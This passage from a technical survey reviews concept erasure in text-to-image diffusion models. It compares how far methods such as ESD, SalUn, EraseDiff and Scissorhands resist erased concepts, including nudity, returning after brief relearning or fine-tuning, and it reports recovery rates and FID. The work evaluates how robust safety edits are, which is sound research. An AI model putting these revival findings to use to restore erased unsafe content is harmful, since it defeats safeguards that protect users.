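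*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) covers the largest set of concepts, 206, but none of the four main image-trained methods. After ESD erased a common object, the model still drew 87.8% of randomly chosen other objects but only 74.6% of similar ones, compared with about 94% of both for the unedited model. Yet FID improved from 42.85 to 34.81. Relying on FID could therefore miss cases where a method erases motorbikes along with bicycles but preserves the overall look of its pictures.

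### Relearning from pictures of the concept

Zhang and colleagues also erased six styles one after another and found that later erasures could bring earlier styles back. If training meant to erase one style can restore another, ordinary fine-tuning might do so more easily.

Polowczyk and colleagues tested how much of an erased concept returns after brief training on a few pictures of it. They started with six pictures, used the edited model to expand them to 33, and trained a small adapter for 500 steps, which took about 15 minutes. They then checked how often the model drew the concept in response to 50 ordinary prompts. Their recovery score is the share of the lost ability that returns:

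$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{rate after relearning}-\text{rate after erasure}}{\text{rate before erasure}-\text{rate after erasure}}$$

The unedited model drew a church for all 50 prompts. It did so for 10% of them after SalUn and 66% after relearning, so the recovery score is (66 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 62.2%. AdvUnlearn, included for comparison, trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts.

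| | Parachute recovered | Church recovered | Garbage truck recovered | FID after erasing church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80.9% | 72.1% | 49.0% | 21.1 |
| SalUn | 84.8% | 62.2% | 51.0% | 17.4 |
| EraseDiff | 52.1% | 51.1% | 17.0% | 17.4 |
| Scissorhands | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 106.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.1% | 18.0% | 8.0% | 18.1 |

SalUn resists relearning no better than ESD overall. EraseDiff resists it better than ESD on all three objects, and its low FID makes general damage an unlikely explanation. This is some of the best evidence for an image-trained method, although the church result is based on only 27 recognised pictures after relearning for EraseDiff and 38 for ESD. Scissorhands resists relearning almost completely, but its FID of 106.4 means its other pictures are very poor too.

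For nudity, relearning recovered 60.2% of the lost ability in ESD, but only 7.9% in SalUn, 7.0% in EraseDiff and none in Scissorhands. Those three models were also more damaged, with FIDs of 33.5, about 233 and 129.3, compared with 18.1 for ESD, so it is unclear how much of the difference in recovery is due to the damage.

### Relearning from pictures of other things

An erased concept can also return after further training on pictures that don't show it. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, fine-tuned edited models on ten related concepts in turn, with 50 generated images of each. For golf balls, these ranged from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They used negative prompts and a classifier to keep golf balls out of the training pictures. The table gives the share of test images in which a classifier found the erased concept.

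| Erased concept | Method | Before fine-tuning | After four concepts | After ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | ESD-u | 0% | 34% | 54% |
| | UCE | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| | SalUn | 0% | 35% | 46% |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD-u | 8% | 29% | 44% |
| | UCE | 31% | 53% | 53% |
| | SalUn | 15% | 56% | 70% |
| | EraseDiff | 13% | 54% | 60% |
| Brad Pitt | ESD | 3% | 39% | 54% |
| | UCE | 4% | 5% | 24% |
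| | Selective Amnesia | 6% | 26% | 33% |
| Angelina Jolie | ESD | 8% | 56% | 52% |
| | UCE | 34% | 32% | 36% |
| | Selective Amnesia | 34% | 55% | 61% |

Golf balls returned about as readily after erasure with SalUn as with ESD. For Van Gogh, SalUn and EraseDiff both recovered more of the style than ESD, which counts against any general advantage from training on concept images. But the fine-tuning pictures included impressionist and expressionist styles, so some of the brushwork may have come from them. Selective Amnesia recovered less than ESD for both celebrities, though it had initially erased Jolie less thoroughly. The study doesn't include Scissorhands.

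The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* describes the order of the ten concepts inconsistently, in one place starting with those closest to the erased concept and in another with the most distant. The order affects how to interpret the results after four concepts, because it would be much more surprising if training on piano keyboards brought back golf balls than if training on golf clubs did.

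*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a defence against this kind of revival, which it describes as consistent across all the methods George and colleagues examined. Their own results are more mixed. After all ten rounds of fine-tuning, golf balls appeared in only 11% of images from UCE and 4% from Receler. Still, revival is common enough that a concept's absence straight after erasure is poor evidence that it will stay absent once someone adapts the model for another purpose. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) also warns that diffusion models can reacquire a forgotten concept through additional learning.

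### How much relearning can show

Fast relearning from pictures of churches doesn't prove that the edited weights still held knowledge of churches. People use small adapters like this one to teach image generators new subjects, so the model may have learned much of what it appeared to retain from the six pictures. As with inversion, the missing control is a generator that was never trained on images of churches. If that generator needed thousands of steps and the edited model needed only 500, the difference would be good evidence of remaining knowledge.

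The golf balls are more convincing evidence because the training pictures were screened to exclude them. Relearning also lowered the FID of EraseDiff's damaged nudity model on COCO captions from about 233 to 59 and raised its CLIP score from 17.97 to 25.15. A few dozen pictures of people can't have taught it to draw buses and kitchens, so the training must have restored access to abilities that were still in the weights. Polowczyk and colleagues also found that training ESD and UCE models on nude images of one sex restored nudity in images of the other. That suggests recall, although a model could also combine what it had just learned with what it had learned earlier about people.

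Research on classifiers suggests how so little training could bring back an erased concept. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes much of the apparent forgetting to a mismatch between the last layer's features and the part that turns them into a label. Fine-tuning would then only have to correct that mismatch, which fits Habbati and colleagues' finding that an erased class remained easy to recover from internal features. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied relearning in classifiers small enough to retrain without the forgotten images. For many unlearning methods, fine-tuning only on the retain set raised accuracy on the forget set from about 50% to nearly 100%. This rise can be judged against the retrained classifiers, a comparison the Stable Diffusion studies lack.

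An erased concept can be restored without new training by changing the model's internal features while it generates an image. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, did this with information from the unedited model and restored cats in 74% of images from ESD-x but 10% from ESD-u. They tested none of the four main image-trained methods, and the added features could themselves have supplied part of the cat.

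Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either. Polowczyk and colleagues interpret it as a deeper form of forgetting, in which new content replaces the original knowledge, and they put AdvUnlearn in this group. But AdvUnlearn edits only the text encoder, so the denoiser should still contain as much knowledge about churches as before. The adapter may have failed because the altered encoder no longer gave it a usable signal for the word "church". Similarly, fine-tuning barely restored golf balls after erasure with UCE, even though UCE changes only how cross-attention handles text.

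The contrast is sharpest for Scissorhands. Relearning restored only 2% of the model's lost ability to draw churches when prompted, whereas the inversion test in *TINA+* recovered churches in 90% of cases. The two groups may have used different weights.
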